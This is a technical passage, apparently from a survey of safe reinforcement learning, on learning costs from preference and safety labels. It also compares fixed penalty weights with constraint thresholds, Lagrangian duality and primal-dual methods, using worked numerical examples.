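An oracle's labels contain even less information. The oracle prefers the trajectory with the lower cost whether the gap is 1 or 100, so any increasing function of cost produces the same labels. For example, policy X has a cost of 0 in 90% of its episodes and 100 in the other 10%, while policy Y always has a cost of 8. If the threshold for average cost is 9, Y meets it and X, with an average of 10, does not. Taking the square root of every cost and of the threshold leaves the labels unchanged, but X's average becomes 1, which is below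 the new threshold of 3.

| | Policy X | Policy Y | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cost of an episode | 0 or 100 | 8 | |
| True average | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Square root of the cost | 0 or 10 | 2.83 | |
| Average of the square roots | 1 | 2.83 | 3 |

The change preserves the order of the three kinds of trajectory, so every pairwise label stays the same. But X, which violates the true limit, now looks safe, and safer than Y.

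A cost model that adds up costs step by step can still produce the square roots of the true totals if the trajectories pass through different states. Say the bad episodes of X spend 100 steps in a pit and Y spends 8 steps on gravel, at a true cost of 1 per step. A model that assigns 0.1 to a step in the pit and 0.354 to a step on gravel gives totals of 10 and 2.83. Only a new kind of comparison would expose the mistake, such as 20 steps in the pit against 8 on gravel. The true costs are 20 and 8, but the model gives 2 and 2.83, which reverses their order. Short segments of varied content supply comparisons like this, which is one argument for cutting trajectories up.

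How much such comparisons reveal about the reward function depends on the environment. Skalse and colleagues proved that noise-free comparisons of fragments never determine the reward's overall scale. In some environments, the comparisons also can't distinguish a reward function from any increasing transformation of its step rewards that keeps zero at zero. They also note that order alone isn't enough to find the best policy when outcomes are random. If the numbers for X and Y are read as returns, X has the higher average, 10 against 8, but Y has the higher average after taking square roots, which preserves the order of the returns. Ranking on return therefore has the same weakness, although no threshold is involved.

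Comparing policies instead of trajectories would give more information. A scripted teacher could average the cost over many episodes of X and of Y and prefer Y, which contradicts the square-root model. A full set of preferences between random mixtures of outcomes determines the scores up to an additive constant and a positive scale factor, a classical result that Skalse and colleagues apply to trajectories. The constant is still unknown, so even these labels can't determine where a threshold lies.

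### What the error rate adds

A teacher that sometimes errs can, oddly, reveal more than an oracle. If it prefers τ₁ with probability p = σ(C(τ₂) − C(τ₁)), then

log(p / (1 − p)) = C(τ₂) − C(τ₁),

and the share of each answer over many labels of the same pair gives the difference in cost. Between trajectories that cost 0 and 8, this teacher errs about once in 3,000 labels. If the costs were 0 and 2.83, it would err once in 18, so the square-root model would soon fail.

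Sampled labels carry less information about the size of a cost gap as the gap grows. When comparing costs of 8 and 100, the teacher errs about once in 10⁴⁰ labels. For a gap of 30, it errs about once in ten trillion, and no dataset could tell the two gaps apart. In practice, sampled labels can measure small gaps, but for large ones they show only which trajectory has the higher cost. The large gaps come from rare, very costly accidents, which can dominate the average cost.

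Skalse and colleagues stress that their result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. For example, the mistake teacher of Lee and colleagues reverses 10% of its labels whatever the gap in cost, so the log odds are 2.20 for every pair. No set of costs can reproduce that for three trajectories, because the gap between the lowest and highest costs must equal the sum of the two smaller gaps. If the training data contain all three pairs of the trajectories with costs 0, 8 and 100 in equal numbers, the best Bradley–Terry fit estimates the costs as 0, 1.63 and 3.27. If the data contain only the neighbouring pairs, the estimates are 0, 2.20 and 4.39. The estimates therefore depend on which pairs are compared, not on the distance from 8 to 100.

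*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) treats both faults in general form: log odds that no single reward function can represent, and a fitted reward that depends on which items the judge compared. It also proves that labels can look highly random while carrying almost no information about reward. An error rate of 40% may mean that two trajectories have nearly the same cost, or that the judge paid little attention. The researcher sets β for a scripted teacher, but β is unknown for people, and doubling every cost while halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

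An unknown scale factor matters little if the model assigns zero to trajectories at the cost threshold. The constraint is then E[Ĉ(τ)] ≤ 0, and multiplying every estimate by 2 doesn't change which policies satisfy it. An unknown additive constant or a nonlinear distortion of the estimates can.

### The safety label as a comparison

A safety label supplies the constant, because the imagined trajectory that Li and colleagues compare τ with lies exactly at the threshold and has an estimated cost of 0. The probability that τ is safe is then σ(−Ĉ(τ)), and the probability that it is unsafe is 1 − σ(−Ĉ(τ)), which equals σ(Ĉ(τ)). Put both into the cross-entropy loss, with ε = 1 for a safe trajectory and 0 for an unsafe one:

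safety loss = −ε log σ(−Ĉ(τ)) − (1 − ε) log σ(Ĉ(τ)).

An unsafe trajectory has a loss of 1.31 if its estimate is −1 and 0.13 if its estimate is 2. Adding a constant to every estimate now changes the loss, so the overall level of the estimates is no longer arbitrary.

This supplies the missing threshold, but the scale is still nonlinear. Subtracting 3 from each square root in the example puts the limit at zero. The trajectories of X then have estimates of −3 and 7, and those of Y have −0.17. Every safety label and every comparison is correct, but the average estimate for X is −2, so X still appears to meet the limit when its true average cost is 1 above it.

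Noise-free labels also do not determine the threshold exactly. The three trajectories have costs of 0, 8 and 100, so any threshold from 8 up to just below 100 gives them the same labels. At a threshold of 50, policy X is safe. Even if a model predicts every cost correctly, these labels therefore do not determine whether to accept X. Labelled trajectories with costs close to the threshold narrow the range.

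The two kinds of label can also conflict when one model has to fit both. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives a small example with language model responses, where cost measures harm. One safe response has its cost fixed at −0.9, and judges label a second response safe but consistently rank it as more harmful than the first. With five responses in the set, there are twice as many comparisons as safety labels, and the best estimate of the second response's cost is about 0.1, on the unsafe side of zero. If the first response's cost weren't fixed, the model could assign the two responses costs of −10 and −5 and satisfy every label. The conflict therefore arises only when something restricts the model's estimates, such as bounded outputs or limited training.

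*Certified Safety Curation* (2026) avoids this problem by keeping preference labels and safety labels separate. It uses preferences to score the trajectories and reserves a budget of 200 safety labels, not used in training, for deciding whether to certify the result. Reversing preference labels made the scores worse but never invalidated the certificate. The check is strict, and only 11% of runs in one comparison earned a certificate.

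Yes-or-no labels are a weak check on average cost. They show how often a policy exceeds the limit but not by how much, so a few very costly episodes can push the average over it. If the cost of an episode has a known maximum, labels at a stricter limit can bound the average. Suppose no episode can cost more than 1,000, and 99.9% of episodes cost at most 8. The average is then at most 0.999 × 8 + 0.001 × 1,000, or about 8.99, just under a limit of 9. To be 95% confident of that 99.9%, a researcher would need about 3,000 labels in a row with no episode costing more than 8.

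### Heavy tails and the dead zone

Li and colleagues argue that the standard Bradley–Terry fit makes dangerous policies look safe. Because accidents cluster, the true cost distribution has a heavy tail, in which a few trajectories with very high cost account for much of the average. The fitted distribution tends to be roughly symmetric. It ranks the trajectories correctly but underestimates their average cost, which loosens the constraint.

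They don't prove that the fit is symmetric, but the gradients may explain why it would shorten a long tail. The gradient that pushes two compared estimates apart has size σ(−gap), which is 0.5 when they are equal, 0.018 at a gap of 4 and 0.00005 at a gap of 10. The gradient of the safety loss shrinks in the same way, so once the estimate for a bad accident is several units above the rest, training barely raises it further.

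In the extreme case, the compressed model assigns −m to every safe trajectory and m to every unsafe one. If a share p of a policy's trajectories are unsafe, the average estimate is m(2p − 1), so the policy satisfies the constraint when p is at most one half. Policy X, at 10%, passes. The model can also overestimate cost. A policy that incurs a cost of 10 in 60% of episodes and none in the others has an average cost of 6, which is within the limit of 9, but the model rejects it. The underestimate that worries Li and colleagues occurs only when costs are rare and large.

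The problem also comes less from the Bradley–Terry model than from fitting it to the wrong labels. Unlimited labels generated by that model would be enough to recover the whole distribution, including its tail, up to a constant. Li and colleagues instead assume noiseless feedback, which determines only the order.

Their remedy is a dead zone of width δ > 0 above the threshold. The loss for safe trajectories stays as it was, and the loss for unsafe ones changes:

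dead-zone loss = −ε log σ(−Ĉ(τ)) − (1 − ε) log σ(Ĉ(τ) − δ).

An unsafe trajectory now has to reach an estimate of δ before its loss falls to what it would have been at zero.

Lemma 3.1 of the paper compares the gradients of the two losses for an unsafe trajectory. The gradient is −σ(−Ĉ) under the plain loss and −σ(δ − Ĉ) under the dead-zone loss. Because σ is increasing, the dead-zone gradient is always more negative, so gradient descent raises the estimate Ĉ faster. With δ = 1, the gradient's magnitude is 0.73 instead of 0.5 at an estimate of 0, and 0.12 instead of 0.05 at an estimate of 3.

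Theorem 3.2 extends this to the whole of training. Both versions start from the same estimate and use the same step size η. After one step the dead-zone estimate is higher, by the lemma. If it is higher after t steps, it is also higher after t + 1, because an update with η below 4 keeps the higher estimate higher, and the dead-zone update gives a higher result than the plain one from any given estimate. By induction, the dead-zone estimate is higher throughout training. Li and colleagues conclude in a corollary that the learned distribution has a heavier right tail.

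The induction is correct under its assumption that each trajectory has its own estimate, which moves independently of the others. A real cost model is a network that adds up costs over steps, so raising the estimate for an unsafe trajectory also changes the cost of any ordinary driving it shares with safe trajectories. The theorem doesn't cover this effect.

The proof also leaves out the pairwise loss, but this gap is easier to fix. The gradient from a comparison depends on the difference between two estimates, and raising one estimate never makes the comparison push the other down harder. With small enough steps, adding the comparisons back therefore leaves the dead-zone estimates at least as high as they were without them. As a side effect, estimates for safe trajectories can also drift upwards. This fix doesn't cover the third term in the full loss, which rewards variance among the estimates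 and can push some down as others rise.

A more serious objection is that higher estimates are not the same as correct ones. In the setting of the proof, the true cost of an unsafe trajectory never enters the update. Start all the unsafe trajectories at 0 and run 1,000 steps with η = 0.1. Under the plain loss they all end near 4.6, and with δ = 1 they all end near 5.6, whether they cost 10 or 100. The dead zone has moved them to the right by about δ without stretching the tail. (The corollary's claim of a strict increase at every positive level also goes too far, since both losses here put every unsafe trajectory above 1.)

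The right size for δ depends on costs that the labels don't record. In the earlier model, which places safe trajectories at −m and unsafe ones at m, the dead zone moves the unsafe ones to m + δ. The constraint then accepts any policy with p up to m/(2m + δ), which is 43% when m = 3 and δ = 1. Rejecting policy X would take a δ above 24, but that δ would also reject a safe policy that incurs a cost of 50 in 10% of episodes and nothing in the rest, for an average of 5. Li and colleagues adjust δ during training until the predicted share of unsafe trajectories matches the labelled share. That share is 10% for both policies, so the adjustment can't distinguish between them.

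The dead zone is best understood as an adjustable safety margin. In Li and colleagues' experiments, covered in a later section, a moderate δ worked better than none or a large one. They also prove that their whole algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy, but the theorem uses the learned constraint. If the learned cost is wrong, the algorithm still converges, but to a policy that breaks the true limit.

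### How many comparisons offline learning needs

The discussion so far concerns what a learner could infer given enough labels. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) study how many labels a learner needs when it has a fixed dataset and sees only which of two complete trajectories is preferred. Their theorem is about return and does not include a cost constraint.

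The algorithm, OPAC, alternates two steps. It first looks for a reward function and a value function that fit the labels, agree with each other, and give the current policy the lowest value relative to the policy that collected the data. It then shifts the current policy towards actions with higher estimated value. The pessimism stops the policy from drifting towards behaviour that looks good only because the data contain little information about it.

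The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The pairs are independent draws from one data-collecting policy, and the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with a fixed β.
- Each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, and the true reward function is among the candidates.
- The candidate value functions can closely approximate the value of every policy, and they stay adequate after a one-step update under any candidate reward.

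Let T be the length of an episode and n the number of pairs. If the approximations are exact and the algorithm runs for at least n rounds, then with high probability the learned policy's average return falls short of the best policy's by at most the order of

√(1 + 1/α) × [T² √(κ/n) + √(cTκ/n)],

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here α and c depend on β and T, and κ measures how well the data cover the best policy. It is the largest ratio, over all steps, states and actions, between how often the best policy reaches a state and takes an action there and how often the data-collecting policy does. If the best policy always uses a passage that the data-collecting policy uses 2% of the time, κ is at least 50, and the learner needs 50 times as many pairs as it would with perfect coverage. If the data never include an action that the best policy needs, κ is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing.

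The data don't have to contain the best trajectory from start to finish. With two actions at each of ten steps, chosen at random, a given action sequence appears on average once in 1,024 episodes, but κ is only 2. This suits offline datasets, where good behaviour is often scattered over many mediocre episodes. DSRL doesn't strictly meet the assumptions, because Liu and colleagues pooled trajectories from many policies and then filtered them. Choosing pairs by uncertainty would also violate the independence assumption.

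Ren and Xie describe the bound as keeping the same leading dependence on T and κ as learning from one numerical score per trajectory, up to constants of the preference model. Those constants can be enormous. From their formula,

α = (β²/2) × e^(βT) / (1 + e^(βT))²,

so 1/α grows exponentially in βT. At β = 1, the factor √(1 + 1/α) is about 210 for an episode of 10 steps and about 10¹⁴ for one of 64. Even the most favourable β, roughly 2.4/T, gives a factor of about 2.1T, so the bound grows at least as fast as T³. This is an upper limit on the error, and Ren and Xie prove no matching lower limit for preferences, so real learners may do far better. But the direction makes sense. As β grows the labels approach an oracle's, and an oracle's labels fix only the order.

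For numerical scores, they do prove that the bound is tight. Reaching an error of e takes on the order of T⁴/e² trajectories, even when the environment is a simple chain with two actions per step and κ is 2. With a reward for every step, the known lower bound is on the order of T³/e². They attribute the extra factor of T to combining T rewards into a single number.

Learning from a yes-or-no outcome can take far more trajectories. Ren and Xie also study tasks in which a trajectory succeeds only if every step does, as with a safety label whose threshold is zero. In their hardest case, only one of the 2^T possible sequences of T actions succeeds, and the data come from random actions. To reduce the expected shortfall in the chance of success to one eighth, a learner needs at least 2^(T−2) trajectories, or 262,144 for 20 steps. The case shows that good coverage of states and actions isn't enough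 when the label is a single yes or no, though most safe reinforcement learning data differ from it because safe trajectories are common.

Applied to cost, the method in Ren and Xie's proof for preferences would estimate how much more or less a new policy costs than the data-collecting policy, without giving the average cost of either. Ren and Xie first show that a good fit to the labels keeps the variance of the model's error on trajectory totals small. An error of the same size on every trajectory doesn't affect this variance. They then use κ to turn the small variance into a bound on the error in the difference between the two policies' averages. To check the constraint, a researcher would also need the data-collecting policy's average cost relative to d. Noise-free safety labels don't provide it, because they show only whether each trajectory is over the limit, not by how much. Noisy labels,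 which are "safe" with probability σ(d − C(τ)), would provide it in principle. But a trajectory far over the limit would so rarely be labeled "safe" that its excess would be hard to estimate, the same problem as in the comparison between 8 and 100.

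## Theory: fixed weights and constraints compared

Weighted ranking, which orders pairs by R − wC, fixes how much return one unit of cost is worth before training begins. At w = 2, a step in a hazard offsets two points of return in every label, and an agent trained on the fitted model uses the same exchange rate. If separate labels rank return and cost, a program can set the rate during training and change it without new labels.

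### One score from two quantities

A model fitted to weighted labels learns a single score, R − wC, from which return and cost can't be recovered separately. At w = 0.5, trajectory 2 from the four-trajectory table, with a return of 22 and a cost of 18, scores 13. A trajectory with a return of 13 and no cost would score the same, as would one with a return of 33 and a cost of 40. Adding any amount K to a trajectory's cost and wK to its return leaves the score unchanged, so even unlimited labels can't determine which combination of return and cost is right. The researcher therefore can't use the model to check a cost limit, or raise w if the agent turns out to be reckless, because the model has no separate cost estimate.

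Further information can separate the reward from the cost. If the true reward is known, subtracting it from the score leaves only the cost term. Labels made with two known weights can also separate them. For example, trajectory 1 scores 10 at w = 0.5 and −50 at w = 2, and dividing the difference in scores, 60, by the difference in weights, 1.5, gives its cost of 40. With fitted scores, this method requires both to be in the same units. Each fitted score also has its own unknown constant, so the recovered cost is off by an unknown amount and cannot be compared with a threshold.

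Richer answers can partly separate the objectives. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) lets the judge answer that two trajectories are incomparable because each is better in a different respect. With two objectives, the odds of preferring one trajectory to the other depend on the sum of the two gaps between them, and "incomparable" becomes more likely as the distance between the gaps grows. Trajectory 2 beats trajectory 3 by 10 on return and loses by 16 on cost, so the sum is −6 and the distance is 26. The paper proves that, for scores linear in known features and sufficiently varied pairs, unlimited answers determine the sum. They determine the distance only up to an unknown scale factor, and they don't identify which objective is which. If the factor is one half, gaps of 3.5 and −9.5 fit every answer as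 well as 10 and −16 do. If the judge never answers "incomparable", the answers determine only the sum.

Separately fitted reward and cost models have unknown scales too, but a multiplier set during training compensates for the difference. If the reward model's estimates are half as large as they should be, the right multiplier is also half as large. The threshold still has to be in the cost model's units, and safety labels help to set it.

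### No weight reproduces the threshold-first order

With a limit of 20, threshold-first ranking puts the four trajectories in the order 2, 3, 4, 1. Suppose some weight w gives the same order. Trajectory 2 must then score higher than trajectory 4:

22 − 18w > 29 − 21w, so w > 7/3.

It must also score higher than trajectory 3, which happens only when w is below 0.625, the break-even weight for that pair. No weight satisfies both conditions.

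A plot of return against cost shows why. At trajectory 2's cost of 18, the straight line from trajectory 3 to trajectory 4 reaches a return of 26.3, above trajectory 2's return of 22, so either trajectory 3 or trajectory 4 scores higher than trajectory 2 at any weight. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, states the general rule that a fixed weighted sum can reach only the trade-offs on the outer, convex edge of what is possible. In the paper's example, the task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below some limit between 0 and 1. With a penalty coefficient below 1, the minimum is at π/2, which ignores the limit. Above 1, it jumps to 0, which gives up more than the limit requires, and at exactly 1 the two ends tie. No coefficient gives the correct answer, which lies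 between the two ends.

Penalizing only the excess cost works better. The score R − w × max(0, C − 20) gives the order 2, 3, 4, 1 for any w above 17. More generally, if costs and the limit are whole numbers, a w larger than the whole range of returns reproduces threshold-first ranking, except for pairs over the limit with equal cost, which it ranks by return. Ramirez and colleagues exempt penalties of this kind from their criticism. But the excess depends on the cost of the whole trajectory. The twentieth step in a hazard adds no penalty and the twenty-first adds w, even if the robot is in the same place both times. A model that scores each step from the current state can't represent this unless the state includes the cost so far.

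### Limits on the average and limits on every trajectory

Threshold-first ranking compares each trajectory's cost with the limit, while a CMDP limits the average cost. To see how much the two can differ, suppose the agent picks one of the four trajectories at the start of each episode and may pick at random. If it picks trajectory 4 with probability p and trajectory 3 otherwise, its average cost is 21p + 2(1 − p), which equals 20 when p = 18/19. The average return is then 534/19, or about 28.1.

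No other mixture within the limit does better. At w = 17/19, trajectories 3 and 4 both score 194/19, or about 10.2, while trajectory 2 scores 5.9 and trajectory 1 scores −5.8, so no mixture can have a higher average score than 194/19. A mixture with an average cost of at most 20 therefore has an average return of at most 194/19 + 20 × 17/19, which is again 534/19.

| What the designer fixes | What the agent does | Average return | Average cost |
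|---|---|---|---|
| Weight below 1/19 | always trajectory 1 | 30 | 40 |
| Weight between 1/19 and 17/19 | always trajectory 4 | 29 | 21 |
| Weight above 17/19 | always trajectory 3 | 12 | 2 |
| Limit of 20 on every trajectory | always trajectory 2 | 22 | 18 |
| Limit of 20 on the average | trajectory 4 in 18 episodes of 19, otherwise trajectory 3 | 28.1 | 20 |

Except at the two weights where trajectories tie, a fixed weight produces a policy that either breaks the limit or gives up more than half the available return. Applying the limit to every trajectory instead of to the average lowers the return by about 6 points, which may be worthwhile. If cost represents tyre wear, the average is what matters, but if the twenty-first step destroys the robot, a policy that takes it in 18 out of 19 episodes is useless. Threshold-first labels steer the agent to trajectory 2, so a researcher who uses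 them is solving the stricter problem, whatever constraint the paper states.

In simulators the two kinds of limit differ most in the worst episodes. *Saute RL* (2022) adds the remaining cost budget to the state to enforce limits that should hold on almost every trajectory. On a goal task with a simulated car, the Lagrangian version of TRPO had an average cost of 16.65 during training, but in a tenth of episodes the cost was 51 or more. Plain TRPO was similar, with an average of 19.88 and a cost of 52 or more in a tenth of episodes. Sauté's average was 0.22, and at least 99% of its episodes had no cost at all. A Lagrangian variant that limits the average over the worst episodes had an overall average of 1.02, close to Sauté's, but its 99th percentile was 39. All the methods had task scores between 2.72 and 2.96, so the stricter limit had little effect on the score here.

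### The zero duality gap

Lagrangian methods train on a weighted score at every moment, which looks odd if no weight solves the problem. Their justification is a theorem about duality. For any multiplier λ ≥ 0, define

D(λ) = max over policies π of E[R(τ)] − λ(E[C(τ)] − d).

For a policy within the limit, E[C(τ)] − d is zero or negative, so the penalty term can only add to its return. Each λ therefore gives an upper bound, D(λ), on P*, the best return available within the limit. The dual problem is to find the λ that gives the lowest bound. The duality gap is the difference between that bound and P*.

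*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved that the duality gap is zero if the reward and cost of each step are bounded and at least one policy keeps its total cost strictly below the limit (Slater's condition). The theorem uses discounted totals and assumes the agent can choose any policy, including randomized ones.

This isn't obvious, because return and cost are non-convex functions of a policy. The proof describes a policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there, with later steps discounted. Average return and average cost are weighted sums of these frequencies. For any weighted average of two policies' frequencies, some policy has those frequencies, and its return and cost are the same weighted average of the original two policies'. If the best achievable return is plotted against the cost limit, the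 curve therefore never falls below a straight line between two of its points. Together with Slater's condition, this makes the duality gap zero.

In the four-trajectory example, D(λ) falls until λ = 17/19 and then rises. Its minimum is 534/19, which equals the return of the best mixture. The two are equal only because the agent can choose randomly among trajectories. If it had to repeat one trajectory in every episode, its best choice would be trajectory 2, with a return of 22, and the gap would be about 6.1.

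Neural networks can't represent every policy, so their gap is small rather than zero. Paternain and colleagues bound it by a quantity proportional to ε/(1 − γ), where ε measures how closely the network can imitate an arbitrary policy. They also concede that most networks in use can't imitate arbitrary policies closely, because these networks output only an average action and sometimes a spread around it. Such a network could not easily represent a policy that usually passes a hazard on the left and sometimes on the right.

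The theorem can also fail when nobody knows exactly how the environment responds to actions. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) requires a policy to do well under the worst transition probabilities in a range, and gives an example with a positive duality gap. The gap disappears when the range shrinks to a single value.

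### Why the right weight is not enough

Paternain and colleagues point out that weights and thresholds trace the same Pareto front, the set of policies whose return can't increase without more cost. However, a designer who wants to replace the constraint with the matching weight faces two obstacles.

Finding the right weight requires solving the problem first. In the example, 17/19 is the right multiplier for every threshold between 2 and 21, so the expected cost can hardly be predicted from the weight. If the threshold rises to 25, the best policy mixes trajectories 4 and 1, and the right multiplier drops to 1/19. The right multiplier also depends on the environment. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a sweep of fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 on five tasks. The largest value that kept the return above 75% of its unpenalised level was 1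 on one task, 10 on two and 30 on the other two. Designers usually have to search for the weight. Ramirez and colleagues describe a search for the coefficient that would make a neural network 50% sparse, which took seven full training runs, whereas a constrained method needs one.

The other obstacle remains even when the designer knows the multiplier exactly. At w = 17/19, trajectories 3 and 4 tie, and so does every mixture of them, with average costs from 2 to 21. Maximising the weighted score therefore does not favour 18/19 over any other probability.

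*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that this can happen in a simple task. An agent moves between a base and two regions, and has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much as possible at the base. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for each step at the base and a fixed weight for each step in a region. If both weights are below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base. If one region's weight is above 1 and above the other's, the agent stays in that region forever. Neither behaviour satisfies both constraints. If both weights equal 1, every state gives the same reward, so every policy is optimal, including those that violate the constraints.

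They also prove that every solution of the constrained problem maximises the weighted score at the right multiplier, but a policy that maximises this score need not solve the constrained problem. Ties of this kind are probably common, because any fixed weighted reward has an optimal deterministic policy, while constrained problems often need a stochastic one. If all the constrained problem's solutions are stochastic, some deterministic policy must match their weighted score at the right multiplier without solving the constrained problem.

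A moving multiplier gets round the tie by switching between policies. Consider the usual update with a step size of 0.01 and an agent that chooses the trajectory with the best weighted score in each episode. While λ is between 1/19 and 17/19, the agent chooses trajectory 4, which is one unit over the limit, and λ rises by 0.01. Once λ passes 17/19, it chooses trajectory 3, which is 18 units under, and λ falls by 0.18. In the long run there are 18 episodes of trajectory 4 for each episode of trajectory 3, which is exactly the best mixture. Because the mixture depends on this switching, a researcher who stops training and keeps the latest policy gets either one that is always slightly unsafe or one with a return of 12.

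Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore train one policy that takes the multiplier λ as an extra input, and after training they keep updating λ from the measured costs while the agent operates. Over time the limit holds with probability one, and the average return falls short of the best by at most an amount proportional to the step size. Another remedy is to store the policies from many rounds of training and draw one at random for each episode, but they consider this impractical for large networks.

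Other researchers treat oscillation as a fault, because it takes the agent over the limit during training. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, damped it by making λ respond to the current violation, its rate of change and the accumulated total, and reported the best results at the time on Safety Gym. The comparison in *Saute RL* found no significant difference between the PID method and the ordinary Lagrangian version of TRPO, despite considerable tuning. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) still lists oscillating multipliers as a frequent problem for algorithms that reuse old data. Damping can also make the multiplier and the solution converge together. In the cosine example, Ramirez and colleagues recovered the correct answer at every limit they tested when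 the damping was strong enough.

All these methods need a separate measurement of cost to update the multiplier λ. In their terms, a fixed penalty is a Lagrangian method in which λ has a step size of zero, and weighted labels fix λ in this way for every agent trained on them.

### A primal-dual method for human feedback

A primal-dual method adjusts the policy and the multiplier together. Liu, Kline and Wei (2026), in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, designed one that learns from human feedback without fitting a reward or cost model. They have in mind conversations with a language model, where reward measures helpfulness. They replace cost with harmlessness and require the policy's average discounted harmlessness to be at least b, which is a limit on cost with the sign reversed.

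The method uses three kinds of answer. Evaluators say which of two trajectories is more helpful, which is more harmless, and whether a single trajectory is harmless in absolute terms. Liu, Kline and Wei assume that:

- the number of states and actions is finite, and a simulator can start from any of them;
- some policy exceeds the required harmlessness by a known margin ξ;
- the formula linking score differences to the share of evaluators who give each answer is known, and its inverse is not too steep.

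The logistic function of the Bradley–Terry model is one such formula. Each round of training then has five steps:

1. For every state s and every action a, the program runs one trajectory that starts in s with action a, and another that starts in s and follows the current policy.
2. M evaluators compare the two, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The program converts each share of answers back into a score difference. If 73% find the first trajectory more helpful, the estimated advantage of action a is 1.
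3. The program runs new trajectories from ordinary starting states, and M evaluators say whether each is harmless. If 27% say yes, the trajectory is about 1 unit short of b.
4. The program multiplies the probability of each action by exp[η₁(A_r + λA_h)/(1 − γ)], where A_r and A_h are its advantages in helpfulness and harmlessness, and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
5. It lowers λ if the trajectories were more harmless than required on average and raises it if they were less, keeping it between 0 and 2/((1 − γ)ξ).

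The program repeats the runs in steps 1 and 3 several times and averages the estimates. It updates the multiplier using only the yes-or-no answers from step 3, because it can't locate the threshold from comparisons.

The guarantee covers the average over all K rounds. With suitable step sizes, both the expected shortfall in helpfulness and the expected violation of the limit are at most of the order of

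1/√K + L√(log M / M) + γ^H/(1 − γ),

where H is the length of the trajectories and L the steepness of the inverse formula. The three terms come from the limited number of rounds, the limited number of evaluators and the cutting short of an endless interaction. An average over rounds is what the switching example would lead one to expect, and it doesn't guarantee that the final policy is safe. To get the promised performance, a user would have to store every round's policy and draw one at random at the start of each interaction.

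The method also needs many answers. For the whole error to shrink like 1/√K, M has to grow slightly faster than K. Liu, Kline and Wei tested the method with simulated evaluators on a random environment with 10 states and 4 actions. With 64 evaluators, one round takes at least 5,184 answers. Most of the improvement in helpfulness came from increasing the number of evaluators from 16 to 64, which hardly affected the violation of the limit. They also give a version that needs fewer answers per round because it compares the current policy with a slightly altered copy instead of testing every action. Its error shrinks only like 1/K^(1/4), and it converged much more slowly in the test.

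The strongest assumption is that evaluators err in a known way. The method estimates a trajectory's distance from the threshold using evaluators' error rates, so it works poorly far from the threshold, where they hardly disagree. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, totals can't exceed 10. If a trajectory is 5 units short of the requirement, there is a 65% chance that all 64 evaluators call it harmful, and the program then records it as about 10 units short. L is also about 22,000 over that range of totals, which makes the bound on the error meaningless for any realistic number of evaluators. If evaluators always agreed and were always right, every trajectory would count as about 10 units above or below the requirement, and the constraint would only require half of them to be harmless. The simulated evaluators followed the assumed formula exactly, so the test can't show how well the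 method would work with people.

### When a fixed weight is the better choice

A fixed weight is much simpler to use than a constraint. It gives one objective that any standard algorithm can maximise, with no multiplier to tune, and produces a single policy that a researcher can save and test. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge these advantages and object to fixed weights only when a requirement is non-negotiable. They add that constrained problems can be hard to solve and that a policy can meet a limit in training but violate it on new data.

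Asking one combined question per pair also halves the number of answers needed. Labelling 10,000 pairs for return and cost separately takes 20,000 answers. At the three to five seconds per comparison that Christiano and colleagues measured, the combined question saves between 8 and 14 hours of a person's time. But each judge then trades return against cost at their own rate, which the researcher doesn't know and which may vary between judges. A judge who thinks in terms of a limit will give threshold-first answers, and the proof above shows that these can be inconsistent with every possible weight.

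When the goal is a trade-off between return and cost, a constraint is the wrong choice. Suppose each step in a hazard causes damage worth two points of return. Then w = 2 is the correct weight, and trajectory 3 is best with a score of 8. The optimal mixture under an average limit of 20 scores −11.9, because the constraint does not penalize cost below the limit and the agent uses all of it. Raising the limit from 21 to 25 adds four steps in hazards per episode for only 0.2 more points of return.

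A constraint also needs a limit that some policy can meet. If the designer sets the limit to 1 in the example, where even the safest trajectory has a cost of 2, the multiplier grows without bound and the agent will give up any amount of return for the slightest reduction in cost, whereas a weighted score still balances return against cost.

A threshold makes the requirement explicit. Anyone can check whether a policy's average cost is below 20, and raising the limit to 25 openly relaxes the requirement. Ramirez and colleagues observe that lowering a penalty coefficient also relaxes it, but looks like routine tuning. Agnihotri applies thresholds to language models, maximising one main objective while keeping the others above adjustable minimums.

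## Simulation experiments with weighted objectives

Computed labels let researchers check whether a model recovers a function they already know. A good result means that the labels, the fitted model and the training together preserved most of that function. It is not evidence that people judge the same way, because the same function produced the labels and scores the agent. Suppose a simulator has no penalty for passing within a centimetre of a vase. Near misses then affect neither the labels nor the final score, so an agent that narrowly misses every vase gets full marks, although a person watching might well rate it lower.

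Some experiments also draw the labels from the same probability formula that the model fits. These experiments can show whether the fitting works, but not what happens when judges follow a different formula. The difference can be large, as with the mistake teacher, whose labels no set of costs can reproduce.

### Labels made under many weights

Mu and colleagues use a scripted teacher that applies weighted ranking to a vector of rewards, one for each objective, using totals discounted at γ = 0.99. Equal scores count as a tie.

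In each labelling session, the program draws 300 pairs of segments and 10 sets of weights, then labels every pair under each set, which makes 3,000 labels. It draws the weights uniformly from all sets of non-negative weights that add up to 1.

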